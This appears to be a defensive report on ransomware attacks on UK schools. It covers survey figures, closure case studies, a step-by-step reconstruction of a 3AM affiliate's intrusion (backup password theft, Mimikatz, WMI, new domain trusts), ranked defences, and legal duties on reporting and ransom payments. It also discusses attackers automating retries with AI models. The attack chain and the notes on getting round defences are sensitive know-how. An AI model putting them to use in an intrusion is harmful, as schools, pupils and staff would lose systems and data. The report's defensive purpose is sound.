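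### How often schools are attacked

| Measure | Primary schools | Secondary schools | Businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number surveyed | 273 | 222 | 2,112 |
| Noticed a breach or attack in the past 12 months | 49% | 73% | 43% |
| Of those, had phishing | 90% | 96% | 88% |
| Of those, had ransomware | 0% | 6% | 3% |
| Of those, suffered harm to their systems | 13% | 20% | 19% |

The survey's definition of a breach or attack includes failed attempts. Only about 6% of all primary schools and 15% of all secondary schools reported harm to their systems, such as lost files or misused accounts.

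About ten of the 222 secondary schools in the sample reported ransomware, or 4 to 5%, compared with roughly 1% of businesses. With so few cases, the true rate for secondary schools could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. None of the 273 primary schools reported ransomware, but a sample that size could easily contain no cases even if one primary in a hundred were hit each year. Across the UK's roughly 20,000 state primaries, that rate would mean about 200 schools a year.

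The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, received reports of more than 80 ransomware attacks on the education sector in 2024, according to the Department for Education's *Cyber security and the education sector*. The survey's rate would imply about 180 attacks a year among the UK's 4,000 or so state secondary schools alone. The survey may include attempts that security software blocked, and it may count an attack on a shared network once for each school that reported it. Some victims also never tell the ICO.

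Medium-sized firms are a fairer comparison for secondary schools than businesses as a whole, because most British businesses have fewer than ten staff. A secondary school may have more than a hundred, plus a thousand pupils with accounts, so a phishing email can reach far more inboxes. Secondary schools look unusually exposed next to businesses partly because of this difference in size.

It is also unclear whether the problem is getting worse. DSIT's figure for secondary schools rose from 60% to 73% in a year, too large a change to attribute to chance. But in a poll of teachers for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, the share of schools with a cyber incident fell from 34% in 2023-24 to 27% in 2025-26 (Muncaster, 2026, *More UK Schools Are Recovering Faster from Cyber Incidents*). Two-thirds of the affected schools recovered immediately, and 7% suffered critical damage. The poll covered secondary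 schools and colleges (Dyson, 2026, *1 in 4 secondaries hit by cyber-attacks, but numbers improve*).

Both trends could be real, because schools could be noticing more attacks but suffering less from them. Teachers mostly hear about incidents that disrupt their work, while the person who answers DSIT's questions may also count emails that a filter caught.

DSIT's survey can't count intrusions that nobody has noticed. If an interviewer had called the 3AM victim on 15 September, when the attacker already had two administrator accounts, the school might well have said nothing was wrong. DSIT also leaves the school samples unweighted, counts private schools as businesses, and does not treat the education findings as official statistics.

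### Staff, budgets and old machines

DSIT's researchers followed up the survey with longer interviews, six of them at schools. A specialist at a primary school said, "Cyber security as such in the school is me." An outside company manages cyber security for 77% of primaries and 54% of secondaries. One secondary school said that security products had become more expensive and that its funding had not kept up.

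Six interviews can't show how common this is. IFF Research's *Technology in Schools survey* (2025), carried out for the DfE, found that 95% of school leaders named budget as a barrier, according to a summary by the staff-survey company Edurio. That figure is about technology in general, so it is only indirect evidence about security.

Nearly all schools told DSIT that cyber security was a high priority for their governors or senior managers. But when Ofqual's poll asked teachers who was mainly responsible for it, 46% said the IT team, 40% said all staff and only 9% said senior leaders. This matters because a technician usually can't approve the purchase of a new server or tell a head of department to stop using an old one.

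Old computers are a risk because manufacturers eventually stop fixing their security flaws, and current security software may not run on them. A specialist at one primary school wanted to replace the school's old machines but could not justify the cost while they could still be upgraded. Newer machines also need prompt updates, but only 45% of primaries and 62% of secondaries have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days.

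An attack in 2023 shows what can happen when a fix comes too late. According to Enfield Council's *Ryshida Ransonware Attack and Remediation Activity for Schools*, criminals used a known flaw in PaperCut, a program that manages printing, to attack a school in the north London borough. The school lost a significant amount of data. (The group's name is normally spelled Rhysida.)

However, schools do better than businesses on most of DSIT's measures. Only 34% of businesses have the 14-day update policy. Among primaries, 89% use some form of two-factor or multi-factor authentication, as do 86% of secondaries, compared with 47% of businesses. This makes it hard to argue that schools are exposed because they neglect security more than other organisations do.

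These are the schools' own answers, though, and most had not had them tested. Only 40% of primaries and 46% of secondaries had a vulnerability audit in the previous year, and fewer paid for a penetration test. A school can also truthfully report having two-factor authentication if it uses it on one system and only passwords on the others.

### Pupils, records and suppliers

A school gives accounts to hundreds of children and has to replace a large share of those accounts every September. It also has to open accounts for new teachers and supply staff, and remember to close them when people leave. Just 58% of secondary schools allow access only from school-owned devices, so in the rest people may log in from personal laptops and phones that no technician maintains.

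Schools face intrusions from their own pupils and staff as well as from outsiders. Among secondary schools that noticed a breach or attack, 10% reported that pupils had got into files or networks without permission, 12% reported that staff had, and 2% reported that outsiders had. The figure for outsiders is probably low in part because a pupil is easier to catch than a professional criminal with a stolen password.

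Staff can also let criminals in by accident. One secondary school's IT team regularly tested colleagues with fake phishing emails, and the share who fell for them had dropped to about 5%. Then the team sent a convincing message about payroll changes, and 17% of staff across the school's trust fell for it.

School records can be unusually sensitive. Tes reported that a ransomware attack on West Lothian Council's schools network on 6 May 2025 compromised reports that social workers and other agencies had shared with schools. *Cyberattack leads to online leak of schools' data* (Tes, November 2026) described the theft and online publication of 320,000 files from a council network in Bristol. Fadilpašić (2026) put the number of schools at 39 in *Hackers publish over 320,000 files stolen from 39 Bristol schools*. The Bristol theft has no known connection to the 3AM attack.

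Only 14% of primaries and 18% of secondaries told DSIT that they held personal data without protection such as encryption. DSIT suggests that the figures may be low because schools hold no personal data, but this seems unlikely, since every school keeps records on its pupils. Some respondents may instead not have known how their school stored its records.

Schools also depend on suppliers for software, online storage and technical support. A supplier that logs in to fix a school's computers needs powerful access, and criminals who break into the supplier may be able to use that access. In the year before the survey, 42% of primaries and 47% of secondaries had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 15% of businesses. These reviews may not be thorough, however. One primary school's specialist asked suppliers for nothing "except a pleasant telephone manner" and had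 no time to check their security.

### One network, several schools

In England, many state schools belong to a multi-academy trust, a charity that runs several schools, often with shared IT. A school that joins a trust usually brings its own servers, accounts and support contracts. The trust may then set up a private link so that central technicians can reach the school's computers, and move the school's staff to a common email system. Later it may merge or connect the schools' account directories and back up every site to the same place.

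Each of these steps saves money but can also help an intruder. An attacker can send commands over the private link as easily as a technician can, and one stolen administrator password gives access to every site where it works.

Schools outside trusts can also share IT. Councils run networks for schools, and most schools in Northern Ireland use a single system called C2K. Bitdefender has not said whether the group of schools the 3AM affiliate attacked was a trust, a set of council schools or something else.

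An attack can spread through a trust, as the Department for Education's account of the Active Learning Trust shows. At 6.30am on 10 July 2024, staff found they couldn't open documents, and a search found encrypted files across ten sites. The trust had to rebuild all its servers from scratch. The response took more than 1,200 hours of work and cost over £500,000. Afterwards the trust put firewalls between its sites and moved its IT administrators' devices to a separate network. The department says the Fylde Coast trust also added a firewall at each school after the attack there.

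A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much these barriers matter. Suppose each of ten separate schools has a 3% chance of a serious intrusion in a year, so an average of 0.3 schools are affected annually. Now suppose the ten share a network so open that an intruder at one school always reaches the others. The chance that someone gets in somewhere is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, and any intrusion affects all ten schools, so the average rises to about 2.6 schools a year. To bring it back to 0.3 without barriers, the central IT team would have to cut each school's own risk from 3% to about 0.3%.

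A central team may well reduce the risk somewhat, because ten schools can share the cost of a security specialist that none could afford alone. Intruders also don't always reach everything. An attack that Powys County Council discovered in April 2026 affected 13 schools in mid Wales, but the attackers took personal data connected with only one of them, and all the schools stayed open (Luxon, 2026, *Students and staff targeted in cyber attack on mid Wales schools*). Because the data was sensitive, the council would not say whether it included safeguarding records, which concern children at risk of harm.

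Shared systems can also cause disruption at schools the intruder never reached. When attackers got into C2K, Northern Ireland's centralized school network, the Education Authority shut down access to the whole system to contain them. The Record's *Cyberattack hits Northern Ireland’s centralized school network, disrupting access for thousands* reports that this cut schools off from teaching materials, assignments and exam revision. Northern Ireland has about 300,000 pupils. Some schools opened during the holidays so that students could reset their passwords.

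### When a school has to close

A business can often ask customers to wait a few days, but a school has children arriving on Monday morning. Blacon High School in Chester suffered a ransomware attack on Friday 17 January 2025 and told pupils to stay at home the following Monday and Tuesday (*Blacon High School closed Monday and Tuesday following ransomware attack*, 2025). An outside security company investigated the attack and whether the attackers had taken data.

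Two days was not enough. *Chester school remains closed following cyber attack* (Titherington, 2025) reported that the school was still shut on the Wednesday and planned to bring back only years 10 and 11, the GCSE years, on Thursday and Friday. Younger pupils therefore seem to have missed the whole week. According to SC Magazine UK's *Ransomware Hit Causes School to Close*, teachers had to wait for technicians to clean their devices before replanning lessons and setting work online.

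Higham Lane School in Nuneaton, which has about 1,500 pupils, was closed for longer. A cyber attack left its staff without telephones, email, servers or the school's management system after the Christmas holidays, according to The Record's *Cyberattack forces British high school to close*. The attack also affected the electronic gates and fire alarms (White, 2026, *Nuneaton school fully operational after recovery from cyber attack*). A school can teach from paper for a while, but it can't safely admit pupils without working fire alarms. Higham Lane reopened on 19 January 2026 after two weeks, but its landlines were still down in early February. It is not clear from the published accounts whether the attackers used ransomware.

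St Anne's Catholic School in Southampton confirmed a ransomware attack. It told parents on Sunday 22 March 2026 and stayed closed for four days, according to Comparitech's *Ransomware gang claims attack and data theft from UK city school*. The headteacher said the school had temporarily lost control of the network that supported its teaching and safeguarding systems. The ransomware group Lynx later claimed to have stolen confidential and financial information, but the school remained confident that nobody had taken any data.

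An attack can seriously disrupt schools even if they stay open. At the Fylde Coast trust, pupils couldn't pay for lunch because the attack had disabled the cashless payment system, so the trust paid to feed them. Some coursework was lost, and about 1,500 pupils aged 14 to 16 had to work towards their exams without important materials.

### Do attackers choose schools?

Most of the evidence suggests ransomware crews take whatever access they find. Lynx mainly attacks government bodies and businesses, especially manufacturers. Comparitech had tracked 389 attacks by the group since July 2024. Victims had confirmed 58 of them, and St Anne's was the first confirmed victim in education. 3AM has also listed very few schools.

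It is harder to tell whether the Enfield attackers deliberately targeted schools. Rhysida had already attacked a school in Dorset, which could suggest a preference for schools. But PaperCut is popular in education, so criminals who scan the internet for vulnerable copies will find schools without looking for them. Secondary schools also have a higher rate of ransomware than businesses, but this is weak evidence of deliberate targeting because secondary schools are much larger than the average business.

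There is a better case that criminals choose the timing. The Department for Education's *Attacks and the school year* warns that ransomware operators time attacks to put the most pressure on schools. It describes the return to school in September as historically the most common time for ransomware attacks in English schools, with another peak in January. Exam season also gives attackers leverage, because coursework and grades have fixed deadlines. An intruder who didn't set out to attack a school can still exploit these periods by looking at the stolen files and waiting until the school is under pressure.

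The department's guidance gives no monthly figures, and some of the September peak could arise without any planning by the attackers. New staff accounts create new opportunities for phishing, and intruders may have spent the summer exploring networks that few people were watching. The 3AM attack fits the September pattern, but its timing could be chance if an affiliate happened to obtain a working password that month.

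Affiliates also decide which victims are worth their time, and a model that saves them hours could change that decision. Suppose an affiliate expects to make an average of £2,000 from attacking a school, allowing for the many that would never pay. If the intrusion takes 40 hours, that is £50 an hour, and a manufacturer is probably a better prospect. If a model halves the time, the school brings in £100 an hour and becomes more tempting.

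## Which defences would have stopped or revealed the attack?

Coker lists the five recommendations that followed Bitdefender's account of the school attack. All five deal with an intruder who is already on the network. Keeping administrator passwords for different domains separate would probably have done the most to confine the attack to one school. An alert for new administrator accounts could have exposed the attacker five days before the encryption. Both judgements rely on hindsight, since a blocked intruder looks for another way, and Coker doesn't say which of these defences were already in place.

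### Separate administrators for separate domains

The first recommendation is to keep each domain's administrator accounts separate, and never to store privileged passwords for several domains together. In the earlier example of a charity with schools A, B and C, the technician would have a different administrator account and password in each domain.

This would have hampered the attacker twice. On 10 September, the attacker would have found passwords for at most one domain in the backup system. On 19 September, the attacker would have failed to set up the two-way trusts, because an administrator has to configure each side and one domain's password would have worked on only one side.

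The drawback for a school is mostly inconvenience. A technician who looks after three domains may give all three accounts the same password, which cancels the benefit. A password manager solves that problem, but it puts the passwords for several domains in one place, so it needs a second factor and shouldn't be open on a server.

A shared backup system is more awkward, because it has to log in to every domain it copies. The charity could pay for a separate backup server in each domain, or give the backup program accounts with fewer rights, though an account that can copy every file can also read every file.

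The separation also fails if the technician logs on to a compromised computer as an administrator, since Mimikatz may then find the password in memory. The NCSC's *Mitigating malware and ransomware attacks* therefore advises administrators not to use administrator accounts for email or web browsing. The agency also recommends multi-factor authentication, so that a stolen password is not enough to log on. Multi-factor authentication hindered the 3AM intruders in 2025, but many such products check only people who log on at a screen or through remote desktop. They may not check commands sent through WMI, which the attacker used on 13 September.

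### Backups an intruder can't reach

Bitdefender's second recommendation is to treat the backup system as a target. A backup plan designed for fires and disk failures can fail against an attacker who searches for the backups. TrustedSec's *Hardening backups against ransomware* explains that backups are unlikely to survive on network storage, or on a Windows server in the same domain as the organisation's other systems. An attacker who controls the domain can encrypt the backups too.

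The main remedy is an offline backup. The NCSC recommends keeping several copies in different places, including one offline, and warns against leaving backup drives permanently plugged in. A cloud service can also work if it protects earlier versions of files from immediate deletion. Otherwise, it may automatically replace good files with encrypted ones. *New guidance on ransomware-resistant backups* introduces a separate set of NCSC principles that a school can use to question its provider.

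An offline copy would have limited the damage but not stopped the attack. Preventing the password theft on 10 September would have required protecting the backup server itself. The NCSC suggests managing backup servers only from a dedicated, locked-down computer and using a firewall that accepts connections only from listed addresses. The servers also need prompt updates. In October, Bitdefender's *Business Insights* (2026) warned that attackers were already exploiting flaws in AhsayCBS, another backup product, one of which had the maximum severity score of 10.

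Suppose a technician rotates three backup drives and unplugs one every Friday afternoon. On 19 September, the newest unplugged drive would have held everything up to the day before, so staff would have lost hardly any work. But it would also have held the two administrator accounts that the attacker created on the Monday, and restoring the directory from it would have brought them back. The NCSC recommends scanning backups for malware before restoring them, but a scan could easily miss an extra account because it isn't malware. The previous Friday's drive would not have held those accounts, although the attacker was already on the network by then.

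Drives are cheap for a single school, and the greater burden is the time it takes to practise a restore. When this defence fails, it is usually because someone left the drive plugged in or nobody discovered until the emergency that the copy didn't work. A backup also can't undo the theft of the finance files.

### Limits on remote commands

Windows creates hidden "administrative shares" on each computer, which let an administrator open its whole disk from another machine. With these shares and WMI, a technician can repair a classroom PC remotely. Bitdefender recommends restricting both. A school can set the Windows firewall on its PCs to accept such connections only from the technician's computer and a management server. The NCSC similarly advises blocking incoming connections by default.

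In September, the attacker sent commands from a database server and later reached 50 machines from an unmanaged host. A sensible list of machines allowed to connect to ordinary PCs would have included neither, so the PCs would have refused the connections. The same rule could have hindered an encryptor running on one machine and scrambling files on another.

The rule can't cover everything, because file servers have to accept connections from staff, and the servers that manage a domain have to accept them from nearly every machine. A domain administrator can also change the firewall rules for the whole domain from one place, and the attacker's tools included netsh, which can change them on a single computer. Still, an attacker who has to change them first loses some time and leaves another trace.

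This has no licence fee, but testing it may take days. Backup and software-installation products often use the same connections as an intruder, so an untested rule could stop the nightly backup.

### Shells, interpreters and the 84% figure

Bitdefender recommends blocking shells and interpreters on machines that never use them. Shells, such as PowerShell, accept typed commands, and interpreters run scripts written in languages such as Python. The NCSC suggests AppLocker, a Windows feature that can restrict a computer to approved programs, and PowerShell's Constrained Language mode, which keeps the basic commands but removes the more powerful programming features.

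A receptionist's PC probably never needs PowerShell, but the technician's PC does, and a classroom where pupils learn Python needs an interpreter. The database server was the best place to restrict such tools. Its database software launched the attacker's commands on 12 and 13 September, so a rule preventing that software from starting a shell could have blocked that step. Some databases run maintenance scripts this way, so the technician would have to check for these before adding the rule.

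Blocking one tool may achieve little. If the school had blocked only PowerShell, the attacker could have switched to wmic, as they did anyway on 13 September.

Baciu cites Bitdefender's study of about 700,000 incidents, which found that 84% of high-severity attacks involved built-in tools. A technician looking at an alert instead needs to know what share of a tool's uses are part of an attack, which is usually tiny.

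Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has 500 computers and each runs PowerShell ten times a day, mostly for updates and routine management. That makes 50,000 uses in ten days. If an attacker adds 200, an alert for every use would produce 250 false alarms for each real one.

Nor would blocking these tools prevent 84% of serious attacks. An attack can involve a built-in tool in one minor step, and an intruder can often bring a substitute. Bitdefender also sells a product that restricts such tools, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the figure. (The school attack fits the finding well, for what one case is worth.)

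### An endpoint agent on every machine

A security agent on the unmanaged host could have blocked some of the attacker's commands or at least recorded them. Attackers often look for hosts without one. ThreatDown's *2026 State of Malware* (2026) describes intruders in 2025 who used unmanaged systems to launch ransomware remotely, often at night or at weekends.

A technician can't install an agent on a server that everybody has forgotten. One way to find it is to compare the computers listed in the agent's control panel with every device the network has assigned an address. The forgotten server will appear only on the second list, along with printers and cameras. If a machine is too old to run an agent, the NCSC's advice on obsolete systems is to segregate it from the rest of the network.

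Suppliers usually charge per machine, so full coverage costs more on a larger network. Even full coverage can fail if nobody reads the agent's alerts or if an intruder with administrator rights removes the agent. The attacker tried to remove it here, so removal should require a password kept outside the domain.

The NCSC is less insistent than Bitdefender, advising organisations to "consider whether enterprise antivirus or anti-malware products are necessary". Bitdefender sells agents, but the 2025 case supports its advice, since agents on the other computers stopped most of 3AM's remote encryption. (That evidence comes from Sophos, which sells agents too.)

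### The alerts the attack should have raised

Several stages of the attack were unusual enough to justify an alert.

| Date in September | Event | Possible innocent explanation | Time before the encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Someone decrypts the passwords in the backup system | Repair of the backup software | 9 days |
| 12–13 | A database server sends commands to other computers | A maintenance script | 6 to 7 days |
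| 14 | Mimikatz runs | A security test | 5 days |
| 14 | New domain administrators appear | A new technician | 5 days |
| 19 | New trusts link the domains | Another school joins the group | Less than a day |

An alert for new trusts would rarely go off, as Baciu noted. A group of schools that links two domains once every two years would get one false alarm in that time. Windows can log a new trust as event 4706, and a technician can set the server to send a message whenever that event appears.

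In this attack, though, the trusts appeared on the last day, a Saturday, so an email to the technician's work address might have gone unread until Monday. The message would have had to reach someone on their phone, and that person would have needed permission to disconnect the schools' networks from one another.

An alert for new administrators would have been more useful here, because it would have arrived on a working Monday, leaving five days to respond. It should cover both new accounts (event 4720) and existing accounts added to the administrators' group (event 4728), because an intruder can promote an ordinary account. The attacker created the two backdoor administrators by separate routes, so an alert for one route might have missed the other. The server should also send copies of its logs elsewhere, since an administrator can delete the originals.

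### What changes when a model handles the retries?

If the school intruder used an AI model, it does not seem to have shortened the attack overall. The intruder encrypted the machines on the tenth recorded day, and the 3AM crew in the 2025 case tried to do so on the ninth. A defender therefore had about as long as before to notice a new administrator or a missing agent.

A defender had much less time between attempts. At 40 to 101 seconds each, nine retries take 6 to 15 minutes. Few school technicians could notice the first error, work out its cause and disconnect the machine before the ninth attempt, but a firewall rule already in place doesn't depend on how fast anyone reacts.

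A model can also make it easier to get round a defence. eSecurity Planet's *How Agentic Ransomware is Changing Enterprise Cybersecurity* describes the ability to improvise after a failed action as the most meaningful advance in JADEPUFFER. A human intruder might give up after PowerShell fails if the alternatives are tedious, but a program can try them all automatically. That makes any single defence less useful and strengthens the case for several layers of protection, which the NCSC calls defence in depth.

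Ladner considers attacks like this easy to detect because retries produce more errors for defenders to find. But somebody has to collect those errors, and the usual rule, which counts wrong passwords, could have missed many of them. The attacker was using genuine administrators' passwords, so many of the failures were probably commands that didn't work rather than refused logins. A better rule would look for one account that sends several versions of a command to the same computer within a few minutes. Technicians also do this when something is broken, so the rule would raise some false alarms, though probably few on a Sunday.

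A school with one technician working a 40-hour week has cover for only 24% of the hours in a week, and the attacker was active on all three weekend days of the intrusion. A school can pay an outside company to watch its alerts around the clock, a service called managed detection and response. The company needs permission to disconnect a machine at night without waiting for the headteacher. A cheaper option is to let the agent isolate suspicious machines automatically, though it will sometimes cut off a classroom PC by mistake. Human crews attacked at weekends long before they had AI models, but faster retries make the case for monitoring somewhat stronger.

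AI may help with the monitoring. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the NCSC, suggests using AI to find weaknesses, investigate threats and automate responses. A model still needs information from the machines it protects. Cristina Anghel of Bitdefender complains that customers with unmanaged endpoints "want AI to close problems that AI cannot see". The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) presents a national programme for using AI agents to detect and respond to attacks. According to FutureScot, it is meant to defend against autonomous attacks on national infrastructure, so a school shouldn't count on it.

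### Is any of the advice specific to AI?

A school should follow Bitdefender's five recommendations whether or not attackers use AI. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* likewise lists the same steps for AI-driven attacks as for traditional ones, even though it cites an AISI estimate that the capabilities of leading models are doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously.

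AI affects how soon organisations need to act. In December 2026, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argued that the progress of leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* tells organisations to prepare for a wave of security updates that will address decades of neglected flaws. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that Richard Horne advises organisations to reduce unnecessary exposure, install updates quickly, and monitor for malicious activity.

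Bitdefender's list of defences leaves out how intruders get in, which is understandable because this attacker's way in is unknown. But the usual entry points are well known, and Everything ICT's *Ransomware in education* (2026) encourages schools to review them. The NCSC's ransomware guidance recommends multi-factor authentication for all remote access and immediate updates for internet-facing systems. Against attackers who pose as a help desk, Sophos recommends restricting contact from outsiders in Microsoft Teams and blocking unauthorised remote-help tools.

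### A ranked list for a school with one technician

The UK Government tells business leaders that Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, is neither expensive nor difficult for most businesses to get. In a school with one technician, that person must still fit the work around repairing projectors and resetting passwords. This order puts first the measures that help against many kinds of attack and that one person can maintain.

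1. Keep an offline backup and practise restoring it. This comes first because it helps however the intruder got in, and even if every other defence fails. The technician should also print the recovery steps and emergency phone numbers, since the school may lose access to its computers. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* likewise recommends a tested response plan.
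2. Require multi-factor authentication for every remote login, and promptly update anything that faces the internet. These measures can keep an intruder out altogether. They rank below the backup because they can't stop every way in, including a convincing phone call. The technician should also sign the school up for the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which can notify it of a possible attack.
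3. Set up phone alerts for new domain administrators and new trusts. This may take an afternoon, and false alarms should be rare. It ranks third because an alert is useful only if somebody acts on it.
4. Separate the administrator accounts. In a school with one domain, this mainly means that the technician uses an ordinary account for email and everyday work. In a group with several domains, it should move up to second place, because it can keep one school's intrusion from becoming everyone's.
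5. Find the machines without an endpoint agent, then protect, isolate or remove them. This takes longer than the first four and may require money for licences or replacements. It should come before paying for round-the-clock monitoring, because the monitoring company would miss much of what happens on those machines.
6. Restrict remote commands and administrative shares. This could have obstructed the September attacker at several points, but a mistake can interrupt backups or remote support, so a lone technician should introduce it a few PCs at a time.
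7. Block shells and interpreters where nobody needs them, starting with office PCs and any database server. This comes last because the exceptions need constant upkeep, and because the attacker had already shown that losing PowerShell cost only 47 seconds.

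## What must a UK school do after an attack, and may it pay a ransom?

An academy trust in England is not allowed to pay a ransom, under a rule that the DfE tightened in 2025. No general law yet stops other UK schools from paying, although sanctions law sometimes does. On 3 December 2026 the government announced a ban on ransom payments by the whole public sector. Any UK school usually has 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) about an attack that puts personal data at risk.

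### Which rules apply where

Education is a devolved matter, so the DfE's rules cover England only. Data protection law covers the whole UK.

| Rule or service | England | Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| DfE cyber security standard | Schools and colleges | Does not apply |
| Risk Protection Arrangement | Open to state schools | Not available |
| Ransom rule in the academy trust handbook | Academy trusts only | Does not apply |
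| 72-hour report to the ICO | Applies | Applies |
| Report to the police | Report Fraud | Report Fraud in Wales and Northern Ireland, Police Scotland in Scotland |
| Planned ban on ransom payments | Public sector | Public sector, as the government describes it |

Who leads the response also depends on the nation. An English academy trust is responsible for its own schools, while in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland a council or central authority usually takes the lead. The response can last many months. West Lothian Council was still updating families about stolen data in March 2026, according to Everything ICT, ten months after the attack on its schools network.

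### The DfE's cyber security standard

The Department for Education (DfE) standard *Cyber security* is one of six core technology standards that English schools and colleges should be working towards meeting by 2030. The date comes from a "long-term ambition" set out in the DfE's *Narrowing the digital divide in schools and colleges consultation response*.

Under the standard, a school should assess its cyber risks every year and review them every term. Pupils, staff and at least one governor should have yearly training. Senior leaders and anyone who handles confidential data must use multi-factor authentication, and technicians must install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days. The school should keep three backup copies of important data, one off-site, and test them every term.

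A senior leader is accountable for most of this, though many teachers in Ofqual's poll put the responsibility elsewhere. A senior leader or trustee should also approve any change to administrator rights before a technician makes it. On the network that 3AM attacked, the two administrator accounts created on 14 September would have had no matching approval, so a technician who checked would have had good reason to suspect them.

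The standard is guidance and sets no penalty. Its deadlines are also confusing, because schools have until 2030 to meet it as a whole, yet several parts include the line "You should already be meeting this standard." Academy trusts are under slightly more pressure. UHY's *Academy Trust Handbook 2026* (2026), an accountancy firm's commentary, explains that the current handbook lists the six standards and includes a reminder that trusts should work towards them by 2030. Only a trust that did very little would fail to meet that duty.

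Cyber Essentials certification is compulsory for colleges and optional for schools, but its requirements overlap with the DfE's cyber standard. According to govukdiff (2026), a site that tracks edits to government guidance, the DfE updated the standard on 24 June 2026 to match new Cyber Essentials requirements, so copies printed before then are out of date.

### The Risk Protection Arrangement

In practice, a school must meet some of the standard if it wants the government to cover its losses. The Risk Protection Arrangement (RPA) is a voluntary alternative to commercial insurance, in which public funds pay for members' losses. The Department for Education's *Risk Protection Arrangement (RPA) for Academy Trusts Membership rules* (2026) set the price at £29 per pupil a year until the end of August 2027. An academy with 1,000 pupils therefore gives up £29,000 of its annual grant. That money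 also buys cover for things such as damaged buildings and school trips.

The cyber cover includes an incident response service and the extra cost of keeping the school running. Each member can claim up to £250,000 a year. Primary academies pay the first £1,000 of a loss, and other members pay the first £2,000. Members that share a network can claim no more than £750,000 a year between them.

That shared limit matters to large trusts. Ten schools on separate networks could claim up to £2.5 million in total, but ten on one network could claim at most £750,000, or £75,000 each, even though a single intrusion could reach all of them. Three schools could claim up to £750,000 either way. The attack on the Active Learning Trust's ten sites cost over £500,000, which would fit under the present limit if all of the costs qualified, though a much worse attack would exceed it.

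The cyber section also works on a "claims made" basis, so a school has to report a claim during its membership year to be covered. Suppose a school leaves the RPA on 31 August and discovers in September that an intruder has been on its network since July. Its claim would apparently come too late, even though it was a member when the break-in happened.

The standard mentions three conditions of cover: a cyber response plan, yearly NCSC training for the relevant users, and backups along the lines described above. The DfE's procurement blog, Buying for Schools (2023), counted four conditions in 2023 and put offline backups first. A school must be able to prove that people did the training. (It would be sensible to keep the certificates somewhere an intruder can't encrypt them.)

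### The first 72 hours

For a school in England, the official guidance leads to roughly this order:

1. Contain the attack. The technician disconnects affected machines and, on a shared network, cuts the links between schools. The technician should avoid wiping machines before investigators have copied the evidence, since Bitdefender's investigation shows how much can depend on one missing computer.
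2. Call the incident line. The Department for Education's *Make a claim through the risk protection arrangement (RPA)* gives RPA members 0800 368 6378 for cyber emergencies. The general advice helpdesk is a different number and opens only on weekdays from 9am to 5pm. A school with commercial insurance should call its insurer.
3. Report the crime to the police through Report Fraud, on 0300 123 2040. The headteacher approves the formal report.
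4. Tell the DfE's sector cyber team. The school may also need to tell the NCSC if the attack causes a long closure, closes more than one school or does serious financial damage.
5. Report the data breach to the ICO.
6. Tell families and staff if the breach puts them at high risk.

A school can take several of these steps on the same day, and someone should tell the governors or trustees early. The fifth and sixth steps are legal duties throughout the UK. The others come mostly from guidance and the terms of a school's cover.

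UK data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The DfE's standard mentions this deadline only for "high risk" breaches, so a school that followed its wording literally could fail to report a breach when the law requires it. Encryption alone can be a breach, because losing access to personal data counts even if nobody stole it.

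The 72 hours include nights and weekends. If a caretaker at one of the attacked schools had found a ransom note at noon on Saturday 19 September, the report would have been due by noon on Tuesday. By then the school might not have known what the 40 stolen finance files contained. The law would have allowed it to send the ICO what it knew and add the rest later.

A school must by law tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach puts them at high risk. A leak of safeguarding records or bank details would probably meet that threshold. The notice must explain in plain language what happened, what the consequences might be, what the school is doing about it and whom to contact. Reaching everyone can be difficult, because a trust may have thousands of pupils and the families' contact details may be on the encrypted servers. The Department for Education's *One trust's story* describes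 a ransomware attack on a trust with over 6,000 pupils and 800 staff.

### May a school pay today?

*Part 6* of an earlier academy trust handbook required trusts to get permission before paying a ransom from the Education and Skills Funding Agency, which then oversaw their finances. The agency discouraged payment because it might not restore access and was likely to lead to repeat attacks. The Department for Education's *Academy trust handbook 2025* (2025) removed the option from 1 September 2025. Schools Week's *Academy trust handbook 2025 changes* reported that trusts now "must not pay any cyber ransom demands".

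That edition was still in force when 3AM's affiliate encrypted the school computers on 19 September 2026. Bitdefender has not said whether the attacked schools belonged to an English academy trust, but if they did, the trust could not have paid without breaking the rule. The Department for Education's *Academy trust handbook 2026* (2026) replaced that edition on 1 October. The DfE is unlikely to have relaxed the rule two months before the government announced a wider ban, but a trust under attack should check the current wording.

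The handbook does not cover council-run or private schools, and neither does the existing ban on payments by government departments, which is described in *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* (Jackson, 2025). A council may have its own policy against paying, and few public bodies seem to pay. In ITPro's *Ransomware payments are banned in the public sector*, Stephen Boyer of the security company Bitsight says the UK public sector "hasn't really been paying".

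Any school, public or private, can also break sanctions law by paying a ransom to a sanctioned person. The UK has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* (2026). A school can't easily rule out that one of them will receive the money, because the name on a ransom note is little guide to who gets paid. Enforcement has been light so far. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only this year.

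### The planned ban

In January 2025, the Home Office proposed banning ransom payments by public bodies and critical infrastructure. Burges Salmon's *UK government moves to ban ransomware payments for public sector* describes another proposal in the consultation, a "payment prevention regime" that would have required other victims to report that they intended to pay. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported the ban, and the Home Office confirmed in July 2025 that it would go ahead with it. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the government also promised to develop the prevention regime and a duty to report attacks. The details were still unsettled in February 2026, according to Goodwin's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* (2026).

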